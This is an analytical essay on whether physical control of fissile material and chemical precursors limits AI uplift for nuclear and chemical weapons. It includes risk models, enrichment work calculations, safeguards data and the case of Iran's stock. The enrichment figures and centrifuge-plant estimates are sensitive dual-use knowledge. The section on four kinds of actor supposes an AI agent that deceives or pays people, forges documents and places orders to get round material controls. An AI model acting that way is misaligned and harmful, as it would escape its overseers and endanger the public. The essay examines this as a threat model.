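# Whether control of physical materials limits AI-assisted nuclear and chemical weapons

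## The claim that materials limit these weapons more than knowledge does

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice this is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. Mined uranium will not explode because only about 0.7 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235. Raising that share, called enrichment, takes specialised plants, and uranium counts as highly enriched once the share reaches 20 per cent. A chemical weapon needs a toxic agent, which is made from chemicals called precursors. Some precursors have large civilian markets, whereas fissile material has few civilian uses and states hold nearly all of it.

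Governments have built much of their defence around these substances. Under its safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert it to weapons. States and plant operators use guards, barriers, sensors and computer security to protect the material from theft and sites from sabotage. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to declare certain work with listed chemicals and to admit inspectors, and many exporting states require licences for the sale of precursors.

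Since the public release of ChatGPT in 2022, technology leaders have warned that such systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction. Analysts call this help uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the comparison has to be explicit because results vary with the task, the user, the model and the baseline. A common reply to the warnings, above all for nuclear weapons, is that the uplift must be small because AI supplies knowledge, which is not what the would-be builder lacks.

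### The four premises

Spelled out, the reply rests on four premises.

1. Nobody can make these weapons without certain materials.
2. States, companies and international bodies control access to those materials effectively.
3. The knowledge that a builder needs is no longer the scarce part.
4. AI cannot get a builder round the controls.

If all four hold, AI adds to a stock of knowledge that was already large enough, and the danger stays roughly where it was.

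The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, made this claim about nuclear weapons in January 2026. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a summary of its workshops with nuclear specialists, identifies the "principal bottleneck" for malicious actors as getting high-quality nuclear material, not acquiring dangerous knowledge. The Forum concluded that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be better than concentrating on what AI models can do. AI developers have an obvious interest in that conclusion because it shifts much of the burden to others.

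Case Lackner and Kara (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that specialists generally consider access to nuclear material the main bottleneck for a group without a state behind it. Their paper grew out of the same workshops, which the Forum funded, so the two statements are hardly independent. But they also write that a group might manage a crude device with information that is already public, citing Wier and Bunn's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006). The belief that nuclear knowledge is plentiful is therefore at least sixteen years older than ChatGPT, which helps the argument because it means the belief was not devised to excuse AI.

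Others rank material first but give more weight to the other obstacles. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls getting the material "the single most difficult step" but says that recruiting experts in many fields, buying specialised equipment and surviving the work are also daunting. Its example is Iraq, which failed despite years of trying, ample money and a dedicated team. But Iraq also never produced enough fissile material, so the example doesn't show which obstacle was decisive.

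Global Security Review reports that Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, believes AI will not help states build nuclear weapons they could not otherwise build. He points out that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material, and he sees no evidence that language models can pass on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Only the first point supports the claim that materials limit these weapons more than knowledge does. If missing skill still stops builders, then knowledge is scarce too, and a future system that could teach the skill would matter a good deal. An argument that relies on tacit knowledge therefore has to be rechecked as AI improves, unlike one that relies on materials alone.

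If the knowledge needed for these weapons is already plentiful, a group that obtains material is more dangerous, because it has less left to learn. Russia Matters' *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* presents a study that found it plausible that a technically sophisticated group could make, deliver and detonate a crude nuclear bomb, given enough fissile material. Anyone who cites that judgement to play down AI's role must also accept that a single serious failure to control material could be enough to allow an attack.

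"Effectively controlled" is the vaguest phrase in the list. It can mean that outsiders never obtain the material, that they rarely do, or that somebody would notice in time to intervene. Knowledge is irrelevant only if outsiders never obtain the material.

### Two senses of a binding constraint

People who call material the bottleneck usually mean that it is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage decides whether a project succeeds. The term comes from economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) was written to help governments choose which reforms to try first. It assigns each distortion in an economy a number, λ, for the direct gain in welfare from easing that distortion slightly, and advises starting where λ is largest. A high barrier can have a small λ. In one of the paper's examples, a country taxes foreign borrowing heavily, but lifting the tax does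 almost nothing for growth because the country lacks demand for investment. The same test applies to a guarded store of uranium. Whether uranium is the binding constraint depends on how much further a builder would get if it were unguarded, not on how heavily it is guarded.

Two different models fit this idea. In one, the scarcest input alone determines the output. A baker with flour for ten loaves can bake only ten, however much yeast there is, so λ is zero for everything except flour. In the other, a project has to succeed at a series of steps, and its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. Making any step easier then helps, and making the hardest one easier helps most.

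Let M be the chance that a builder obtains the material, K the chance that the builder then knows enough to turn it into a working weapon, and D the chance of delivering it. The chance of success is the smallest of M, K and D in the first model, and M × K × D in the second. The values M = 0.02, K = 0.5 and D = 0.5 are invented for illustration.

| Change | Scarcest input decides | Chances multiply |
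|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Knowledge becomes perfect (K from 0.5 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Material becomes ten times likelier (M from 0.02 to 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Both changes together | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both columns show that material is the thing to guard, but they differ on how much AI adds to the danger. Perfect knowledge adds nothing if the scarcest input determines the outcome, but it doubles the danger if the chances multiply. It can't do more than that, because its chance can only rise from 0.5 to 1. Access to material has far more room to grow, and making it ten times likelier raises the danger tenfold.

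In the second model, perfecting an input multiplies the result by one divided by that input's starting value. Perfect knowledge would therefore at most double the chance of success for a team of experienced engineers with K at 0.5. For a novice with K at 0.01, it would multiply the chance by up to a hundred, though the result may still be very small. So the claim that materials are the tighter limit depends on knowledge being plentiful if material is merely hard to get, but not if it is strictly out of reach.

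The multiplying model is closer to how specialists have modelled nuclear terrorism. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, started from the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of getting one, and from the yearly chance that each makes a serious attempt. In each attempt, a group could try to obtain the material in four ways, each with its own chance of success: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, purchase on a black market, or a gift or sale from a state. If it succeeded, it still had to turn the material into a working device, deliver it and detonate it.

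Bunn's illustration assumes two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of trying in a given year. Averaged over the four ways of getting material, an attempt to get it succeeds one time in five. Conversion has a 0.4 chance of success and delivery 0.7, so the whole attempt has a 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.056, chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then just over 3 per cent a year and 29 per cent over ten years. Bunn offered the figures as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own.

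On these values, material is the scarcer input, as the argument holds, but by a modest margin. Guaranteed access to material would multiply the chance per attempt by five. Guaranteed conversion would multiply it by two and a half, raising the ten-year figure from 29 to about 60 per cent. AI could not deliver all of that increase, since conversion also takes people, equipment and time. Still, better knowledge could double the risk even if material is the main bottleneck, a possibility that people who call material the main bottleneck often write as if they had ruled out.

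Bunn's model also includes the number of groups that try, which the table above leaves out. With the same invented values, if four groups make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴, or about 2 per cent. If AI makes knowledge perfect and also persuades eight more groups to try, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹², or about 11 per cent. The total rises almost sixfold, even though perfect knowledge only doubles the chance that each attempt succeeds. The extra groups would add no risk only if the chance of getting the material were exactly zero.

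AI might lead more groups to try. Bunn thought that a group's willingness to try probably depends on how it rates its chances, so even false confidence could add attempts. He also put the number of plausible nuclear terrorist groups at one or two when he wrote, and thought it had probably been zero until the late 1980s. But Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons proliferation that draws on an expert survey, stress that capability does not create intent. Most violent groups have access to conventional weapons, which are easier to get and control. The example assumes that the number of attempts triples, but no evidence supports this. Extra groups would also be less capable on average than those already trying, and a failed theft tends to make the next one harder.

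None of these models can establish how large the danger is. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. It considers the numbers misleading, because there is no record of past attacks from which to derive them, and recommends using the models to find out where experts disagree. The review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* argues that two prominent studies greatly exaggerated the threat of terrorists building a bomb from acquired fissile material. History also does little to show which estimates are right. Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years since Bunn published, but his illustrative figure of 29 per cent per decade implied about an even chance of no attack over that period.

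### When knowledge changes which materials a builder needs

So far M and K have been independent inputs, but new knowledge can change which materials will work, so a gain in K can also raise M. In the invented example, suppose perfect knowledge reveals alternatives that make material three times easier to obtain, raising M from 0.02 to 0.06. The result is 0.06 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.03, which is six times the starting value instead of twice. Economists would call this substitution, and it is the main reason to treat nuclear and chemical weapons separately.

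Almost nothing can substitute for the fissile material in a nuclear explosive, because the chain reaction needs particular isotopes whatever the design. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls plutonium and enriched uranium excludable, meaning that their owners can keep others from getting them, while anyone can copy technical knowledge without limit. Bajema and Zarka agree that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. Knowledge can make a difference one step earlier. Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that AI guidance and 3D printing together might let a state make parts for fissile material production that it would otherwise have to import under export controls. The state would still need uranium, buildings, power and years of work.

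Material controls constrain chemical weapons less than nuclear ones, because many different molecules are toxic and chemists can often make the same molecule from different starting materials. Retrosynthesis software finds such alternatives by planning backwards from a target molecule to chemicals that a laboratory can obtain. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help find alternative routes, including routes around export controls, and they see no comparable workaround for nuclear weapons. Restricting one input also makes its substitutes more valuable, which gives people a reason to look for them. However, established methods already work for the traditional agents, so there is little reason to innovate, and an unfamiliar route still requires someone who can handle dangerous chemicals safely and without attracting attention. Physics makes certain materials nearly indispensable for a nuclear weapon,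 but the materials a chemical weapon requires depend partly on which routes people know.

Material and knowledge also overlap in a way that does affect nuclear weapons, because stealing material requires knowing where it is and how its owners guard it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that site security depends partly on keeping such information from attackers, and it worries that AI could piece it together from scattered public documents. The Forum's bottleneck statement concerns knowledge of weapons, so it doesn't cover this information, which belongs to M, the input with the most room to grow.

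### Four kinds of actor

Whether the premises hold depends on who is seeking the weapon. Given enough time, a state can make its own fissile material, and physical security does not keep a government out of its own plants. The controls on a state are export licences that slow it down, inspections and intelligence that expose its work, and the sanctions or air strikes that may follow. Allison and Herzog do not dispute that a state needs fissile material, but they argue that monitoring has concentrated on producing it because production is visible, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories. If AI helps a state shrink or disguise production, the state still needs the material, but other countries get less warning. Allison and Herzog support this argument with a formal model, which they present as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

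The nuclear version of the argument is strongest for organised groups without a state. Enrichment is far beyond their abilities, so they would have to steal fissile material, buy it or get it from a sponsor. Bunn considered deliberate transfer by a state extremely unlikely in all but a few circumstances. Tobey recounts that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo contemplated acquiring nuclear weapons before it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that material controls stop nuclear projects more effectively than chemical ones.

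A lone person has no team, little money and usually no relevant training. They cannot build a nuclear explosive with or without AI. A toxic chemical is more feasible, because harming a few people takes far less precursor than an army needs. A lone person also starts with the least knowledge (K), so AI could give them the largest proportional uplift, even if most of the people it helps still cannot complete the work.

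The remaining actor is an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps to pursue a task through software, in this case without a human who wants the weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates human misuse, such as chemical or biological uplift, from harm by an AI with aims of its own. Uplift compares what an actor can do with and without AI, so the concept does not apply to an AI agent. Knowledge of weapons may be the agent's smallest obstacle, since every physical step would require a person it has deceived or paid, or a machine it controls. It might directly interfere with computers, forge documents and place orders, all of which affect access to material. The risk from this actor depends almost entirely on whether AI can get round the controls on materials.

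### An explosive, a radiological device and sabotage

"Nuclear threat" covers three things that need quite different materials. One is a nuclear explosive, which releases energy through a chain reaction and requires a substantial amount of fissile material. The argument that scarce material limits weapons is about nuclear explosives.

A radiological device, or dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a chain reaction. It contaminates an area and frightens people, but would kill far fewer of them than a nuclear explosion. It requires neither enrichment nor plutonium, because hospitals and industry worldwide use other strongly radioactive sources. Case Lackner and Kara excluded those sources to keep their study manageable, but noted that the same concern about overcoming security applies to the places that house them. Their finding about the bottleneck therefore does not cover dirty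 bombs, and the rarity of fissile material does not protect against them.

An attacker who sabotages a nuclear plant does not need to acquire radioactive material, because it is already in the reactor or the fuel store. The aim is to defeat the systems that keep it there. The Frontier Model Forum lists sabotage next to theft as one of the two most severe outcomes, but its remark about high-quality nuclear material applies only to theft. Sabotage is limited by access to the plant's safety systems, either physically or through its computers. Case Lackner and Kara expect that an attacker would probably still need to be physically present at the highest-risk facilities, a judgement based on how plants are built and run, not on how hard it is to obtain uranium or plutonium.

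## Fissile material and enrichment as limits on nuclear weapons

A nuclear explosive depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that split further nuclei. Only a few isotopes, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. Uranium-238, which makes up 99.3 per cent of natural uranium, absorbs too many neutrons without splitting. These are properties of the nuclei, so the first premise, that certain materials are indispensable, is very secure for nuclear explosives.

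Physics also makes the material hard to produce. The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Enrichment plants use the difference in their mass, which is little more than 1 per cent. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so a plant has to link many of them. Before enrichment, a separate conversion plant has to turn the uranium into a gas, as the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* explains. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a producer has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely behind thick shielding.

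To enrich uranium for a weapon, a small group would need a supply of uranium, specialised machines, a site and several years without being discovered. There is no public record of a non-state group doing this.

### How much material counts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calls it incorrect to treat these figures as the minimum for a bomb or the amount in a typical one, as writers often do. The figures allow for material lost in processing and are not critical masses. The IAEA uses them to schedule inspections often enough that a state could not divert one significant quantity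 between visits.

Lowering the IAEA's significant quantities would be expensive because of the inspection timetable. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the 4 kg figure, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its budget is already too small. He adds that if a state can build a weapon from less than a significant quantity, the system has a gap that somebody should keep under review.

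The strictest rules of physical protection apply to what an international convention calls Category I material. According to Case Lackner and Kara, this category starts at 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium, if the material has not been irradiated in a reactor. These thresholds are a fifth of the significant quantity for uranium and a quarter for plutonium.

The two sets differ because they address different adversaries. Inspectors watch a state that already owns the material, and they succeed if they notice a diversion in time for other governments to react. Guards try to stop a thief, and noticing the theft afterwards is much less useful. If the strictest protection began only at a full significant quantity, a group could collect enough through several smaller thefts from less protected sites.

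### The work of enrichment

Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that the laws of thermodynamics fix how much of this work a given product requires. A plant takes in a mass F of uranium, the feed, and divides it into a product P with more uranium-235 and a waste W with less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* gives the formula:

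SWU = W·V(x_w) + P·V(x_p) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

Each x is the share of uranium-235 in its stream. V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the share of either one grows beyond half. The formula therefore measures how much the plant has separated the isotopes.

Suppose a state wants one significant quantity in the form of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The 25 kg of uranium-235 then comes in 27.8 kg of product. If the plant starts from natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste, it needs 6,062 kg of feed and discards 6,035 kg. V is 5.771 for the waste, 1.758 for the product and 4.869 for the feed, which gives:

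(6,035 × 5.771) + (27.8 × 1.758) − (6,062 × 4.869) ≈ 5,360 units

A plant that leaves 0.4 per cent uranium-235 in the waste uses more uranium but only about 4,700 separative work units. The figure usually used in policy debates is about 5,000.

The same formula gives the enrichment work that remains if the state starts with partly enriched uranium. The table assumes throughout that the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

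| Starting uranium | Feed for one significant quantity | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7 per cent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | none |
| Reactor fuel, 3.5 per cent | 780 kg | 1,980 units | 63 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 126 kg | 510 units | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 42 kg | 130 units | 98 per cent |

The size of an enrichment step is best measured by how much it multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, rather than by the percentage points gained. That ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium (0.7 per cent uranium-235), 1 to 28 in reactor fuel (3.5 per cent), 1 to 4 at 20 per cent, 3 to 2 at 60 per cent and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent. Each step multiplies it by between five and seven, so by this measure going from 0.7 to 3.5 per cent is similar to going from 60 to 90 per cent. However, the first step requires processing six tonnes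 of uranium and the last only 42 kg.

Making reactor fuel takes well over half of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, which is why diplomats argue so much about stocks of enriched uranium that no weapon could use directly. The legal line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, at 20 per cent, is not a physical threshold. Some new reactors are designed to use fuel just below that line. Such fuel counts as low-enriched, although nine-tenths of the work is done.

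Published estimates put the output of Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, at slightly less than one separative work unit (SWU) a year. At 0.9 SWU each, about 6,000 IR-1s would have to run for a year to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, but only about 140 if they started from uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Urenco USA's *UUSA achieves 50 Million SWU Milestone* (2024) reports that its commercial plant produced 50 million SWU between June 2010 and March 2024. That averages about 3.6 million a year, so the plant produces the 5,360 SWU needed when starting from natural uranium in roughly half a day.

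Operators could not simply switch such a plant to weapons uranium for an afternoon, because its machines are arranged to make reactor fuel. The World Nuclear Association states that weapons uranium would need specially designed plants. Still, the comparison explains why inspectors watch commercial enrichment so closely. Enrichment capacity is no longer scarce for a country that hosts a large plant, and inspection and the country's own restraint keep it from making a weapon.

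### Four layers of control

Safeguards are checks on governments, in which inspectors compare a state's accounts of its nuclear material with what they measure and count at its plants. Inspectors can report a discrepancy, but they cannot stop anyone from removing material. Their access varies by state. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers offer selected facilities, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, accept inspection only of particular items.

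Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that year that material in the five nuclear powers' selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use, or that the states had withdrawn it from safeguards as their agreements allow. The IAEA reported nothing about the rest of their material because it does not inspect that material.

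Each state runs its own physical protection to prevent theft of nuclear material. The convention that defines Category I sets common standards, but no international inspectorate checks these security measures as the IAEA checks states' nuclear material accounts.

Export controls restrict states that lack equipment, but they work only on what a country has to import. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, publishes guidelines that its members apply voluntarily. The version the IAEA (2011) circulated attaches conditions to the most sensitive transfers. The buyer must not be in serious breach of its safeguards obligations, must have effective export controls, and must assure the supplier that it will not use the goods to make an explosive.

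Minimisation has an advantage over the other layers because it removes the material that an intruder, forger or corrupt employee could steal. Many research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium, and governments have been converting them to fuel enriched to below 20 per cent. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, describes efforts to dilute and eliminate Norway's remaining stock and a Belgian commitment to keep reducing civilian use. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of specialists, reports that Russia supplies highly enriched fuel for China's CFR-600 breeder reactor under a contract that covers the first seven years of operation.

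### World stocks and what goes missing

The latest estimates, in IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), put the world's stock of weapon-usable material at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025.

| Tonnes | Total | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | 140 | 8 |
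| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 430 | 165 |

Less than a tenth of the total is under any international check. The true share is probably slightly smaller, because this figure includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States is allowed to monitor under a 1997 agreement but probably does not inspect at present. Most of the rest is probably well guarded, but outsiders have to rely on the owners' assurances. The second premise, effective control, therefore rests mainly on trust in the nuclear-armed states.

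Small errors also matter because the amounts are so large. The plutonium alone comes to more than 70,000 significant quantities, so a discrepancy of one part in ten thousand would be 57 kg, or about seven significant quantities.

Stocks of fissile material are not shrinking much. India, Pakistan and, most experts believe, Israel still produce it for military purposes, and North Korea can. The American and Russian programmes to dispose of surplus plutonium have stalled. According to IPFM, the United States ended its plan to dilute and bury the material in May 2025 and offered it to industry, and Russia formally left the joint disposal agreement that October. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports about 379 tonnes of plutonium declared as civilian at the end of 2024, some 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. Only 146 tonnes were under international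 safeguards.

Evidence of losses comes mainly from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 countries report nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped regulatory control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Only 14 per cent of all incidents involved nuclear material, and most of the rest involved radioactive sources such as those used in industry and medicine. Most seizures of material that could be used in weapons involved only grams. A few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

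Recent years look similar. The IAEA (2025) classed three of the 147 incidents reported for 2024 as probable trafficking or malicious use. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, summarizing the same data, adds that none of the three involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium and that the authorities recovered all the material. The count rose to 236 for 2025, but Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the increase to late reporting of earlier incidents.

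The evidence would look much the same whether control over fissile material were tight or a few competent thieves had stolen some and not been caught. States report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 reported anything in 2025. The database is also bound to overrepresent amateurs, because every seizure is a smuggling attempt that failed. The IAEA describes most traffickers as opportunists with little planning or skill, but it has also recorded a few better organised cases in the past decade, and it does not know how many sales have succeeded. The seizures of the early 1990s show that M, the chance of obtaining the material, was once above zero. More than thirty years without a kilogram-sized seizure is reassuring, but it does not establish that M is now close to zero.

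Nearly 70 per cent of the thefts reported in the past decade happened in transit. Most of these involved industrial sources in ordinary vehicles, so the figure is weak evidence about the security of armed plutonium convoys. Even so, handing surplus plutonium to industry will probably require moving more of it.

### States that build their own centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the US State Department, forcefully disputes the idea that export controls can stop a state from making fissile material in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He examined the gas centrifuge, which most recent nuclear programmes have chosen and which separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed.

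He argued that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is simple enough for nearly all states to build without foreign help or any material that exporters can control, and that country after country has built it. He added that a small centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. He therefore argued that policy should turn from restricting technology to the reasons states want weapons. He drew on the history of some twenty programmes, formerly secret American and British government studies and, as he told MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s.

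*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a blog post by Milan (2025), quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and it would fit in a school cafeteria. A single diesel generator could power it, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. A report by nuclear specialists, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004), an American think tank, had already found that small secret plants were far easier to build and run than experts had thought 25 years earlier.

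The historical record is mixed on whether countries need foreign help to enrich uranium. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic review of Kemp's article by a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries did so with minimal resources. On either count, about a third of the programmes relied on foreign help. The self-reliant group also includes industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what a poor country could do today. A study of countries that built centrifuges will tend to miss those that were deterred by the obstacles and never started.

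*Preventing Illegal Exports*, a collection of case studies, recounts that the leaders of Iraq's secret centrifuge programme in the late 1980s realised early that they could not make the parts accurately enough and would need help from abroad. This does not refute Kemp, because they were aiming at a modern Western machine and his claim concerns a much cruder one. But it suggests that governments don't always choose the simple design that would free them from suppliers. If they attempt a design they can't build alone, export controls hinder them more than the physics of enrichment would require.

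Kemp thinks controls have some value. By Jenkins's account, he accepts that they force states to develop the technology at home, delay them while they solve the problems that follow, and limit how good their centrifuges can be. The value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses it. A programme that takes ten years instead of five gives inspectors, spies and diplomats longer to find it and respond. Kemp would answer that small plants are hard to find however long the programme takes.

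He also points out that a state has to know how to run a research and development programme, an ability that export lists cannot cover. In Libya, and possibly Iraq, internal politics and bureaucracy seem to have been the limit. Libya bought equipment from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and still did not succeed. This suggests that $20 million may not be enough to put enrichment within reach of a rich terrorist group. The price assumes a capable team that is left alone to work, which two governments with oil money and their own territory struggled to provide.

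Most states that could enrich uranium for weapons have not done so. Kemp attributes this to their economic and security ties to countries that oppose proliferation, and to the general condemnation of nuclear weapons. Jenkins counted only nine states suspected of secret nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of them gave it up well short of a weapon. In the terms of *Growth Diagnostics*, the binding constraint on a country like Sweden is that it does not want the bomb, so better technology would make almost no difference (its λ is close to zero). For a determined government, the constraint is time and organisation. Neither kind of state is limited by access to fissile material in the way a terrorist group is.

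### Iran's unverified uranium

Iran is a harder test because it had already done most of the enriching. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the calculation above, enriching to that level is some 98 per cent of the work. The stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report carried by Castanet, quotes a similar estimate from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who said the stock could allow as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

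Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, gives the sequence of events. The IAEA halted verification when the bombing began on 13 June and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites that autumn, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. A second war began in February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

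That report, dated 13 November 2026, says that the IAEA lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records showing that today's material is the material inspectors counted before. Once the chain breaks, they have to find and measure everything again. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, nor the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The IAEA therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some material.

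The IAEA has not concluded that Iran has diverted any nuclear material. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had stayed where it was before the war. The strikes also destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, so even the small amount of enrichment that remains would need centrifuges that survived or that inspectors never saw. The IAEA is particularly worried about an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 and that nobody has inspected. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time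 in twenty years.

Inspectors lost track of the Iranian uranium because a war and a political decision ended their access, not because anyone stole it or slipped it past them. AI had no part in it. No international body can now confirm the location of this uranium, which amounts to more than fifty times the Category I threshold. If "effectively controlled" means that somebody would notice a diversion in time to act, this material is not effectively controlled, however well the Iranian state may be guarding it from thieves.

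### Whether AI could make enrichment easier

In *AI and atoms*, He and Degtyarev (2023) make the fullest case that AI could help produce fissile material. They reviewed how civilian industry uses AI and asked which uses would carry over to making nuclear material. Some systems learn how a machine normally runs and warn of faults before it breaks down. Others adjust industrial process settings or part designs to improve performance, and He and Degtyarev cite work from as early as 2002 that applied such methods to centrifuges. A more ambitious use would be automated discovery, in which AI finds new separation methods, much as it has learned to predict protein structures.

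He and Degtyarev expect the most from automated discovery, but they concede that in September 2023 it was still at an early stage in nuclear science, with few applications ready even for feasibility studies. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so readers should not rely much on that concession today. Their point that fault detection and optimisation need data from the machines in question is less dated, and it means that these techniques mostly help somebody who already runs a plant. They therefore recommend that governments control sensitive data and computing infrastructure, since the algorithms are freely available.

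Later specialists, including Bajema, Zarka and Ian Stewart, have mostly been sceptical. The experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted in 2025 expected AI to provide most of its uplift in choosing targets and planning attacks. This fits the view that AI will help people more with reaching existing material than with making it. But Case Lackner and Kara's project covered theft and sabotage, not production, so it does not show that AI would not help with production.

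No software can change the 5,360 separative work units required, because they follow from the starting and finishing concentrations. AI could only raise the output of each centrifuge, keep more centrifuges running, or shorten the time it takes to build them. Suppose it raised output by a fifth. The state in the earlier example would then need about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges instead of 6,000. Starting from uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of natural uranium would cut the number to fewer than 600. Having partly enriched uranium thus reduces the number of centrifuges needed far more than any plausible gain in efficiency, so controlling existing stocks remains the better use of effort.

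AI is more likely to help by shortening development. If Kemp is right, most capable states could already build a basic centrifuge, so AI would save them some time but would not give them a new ability. It would help more in a state like Libya, with money and intent but too few people who can diagnose why a machine keeps failing or keep a long project on course. AI systems that can reason through engineering problems might make up for some of that shortage. No public evidence shows that any enrichment programme has used them this way, and good technical advice may not much help a government whose officials conceal failures from one another. If AI did shorten development, other governments would lose some of the time that export controls now give them.

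## Precursor controls as limits on chemical weapons

Many chemical weapons precursors are also used to make pesticides, plastics, dyes or medicines. Governments can't keep these chemicals from industry, so they monitor who makes, sells and ships them and leave most of the trade open.

### A ban on purposes, with lists for inspectors

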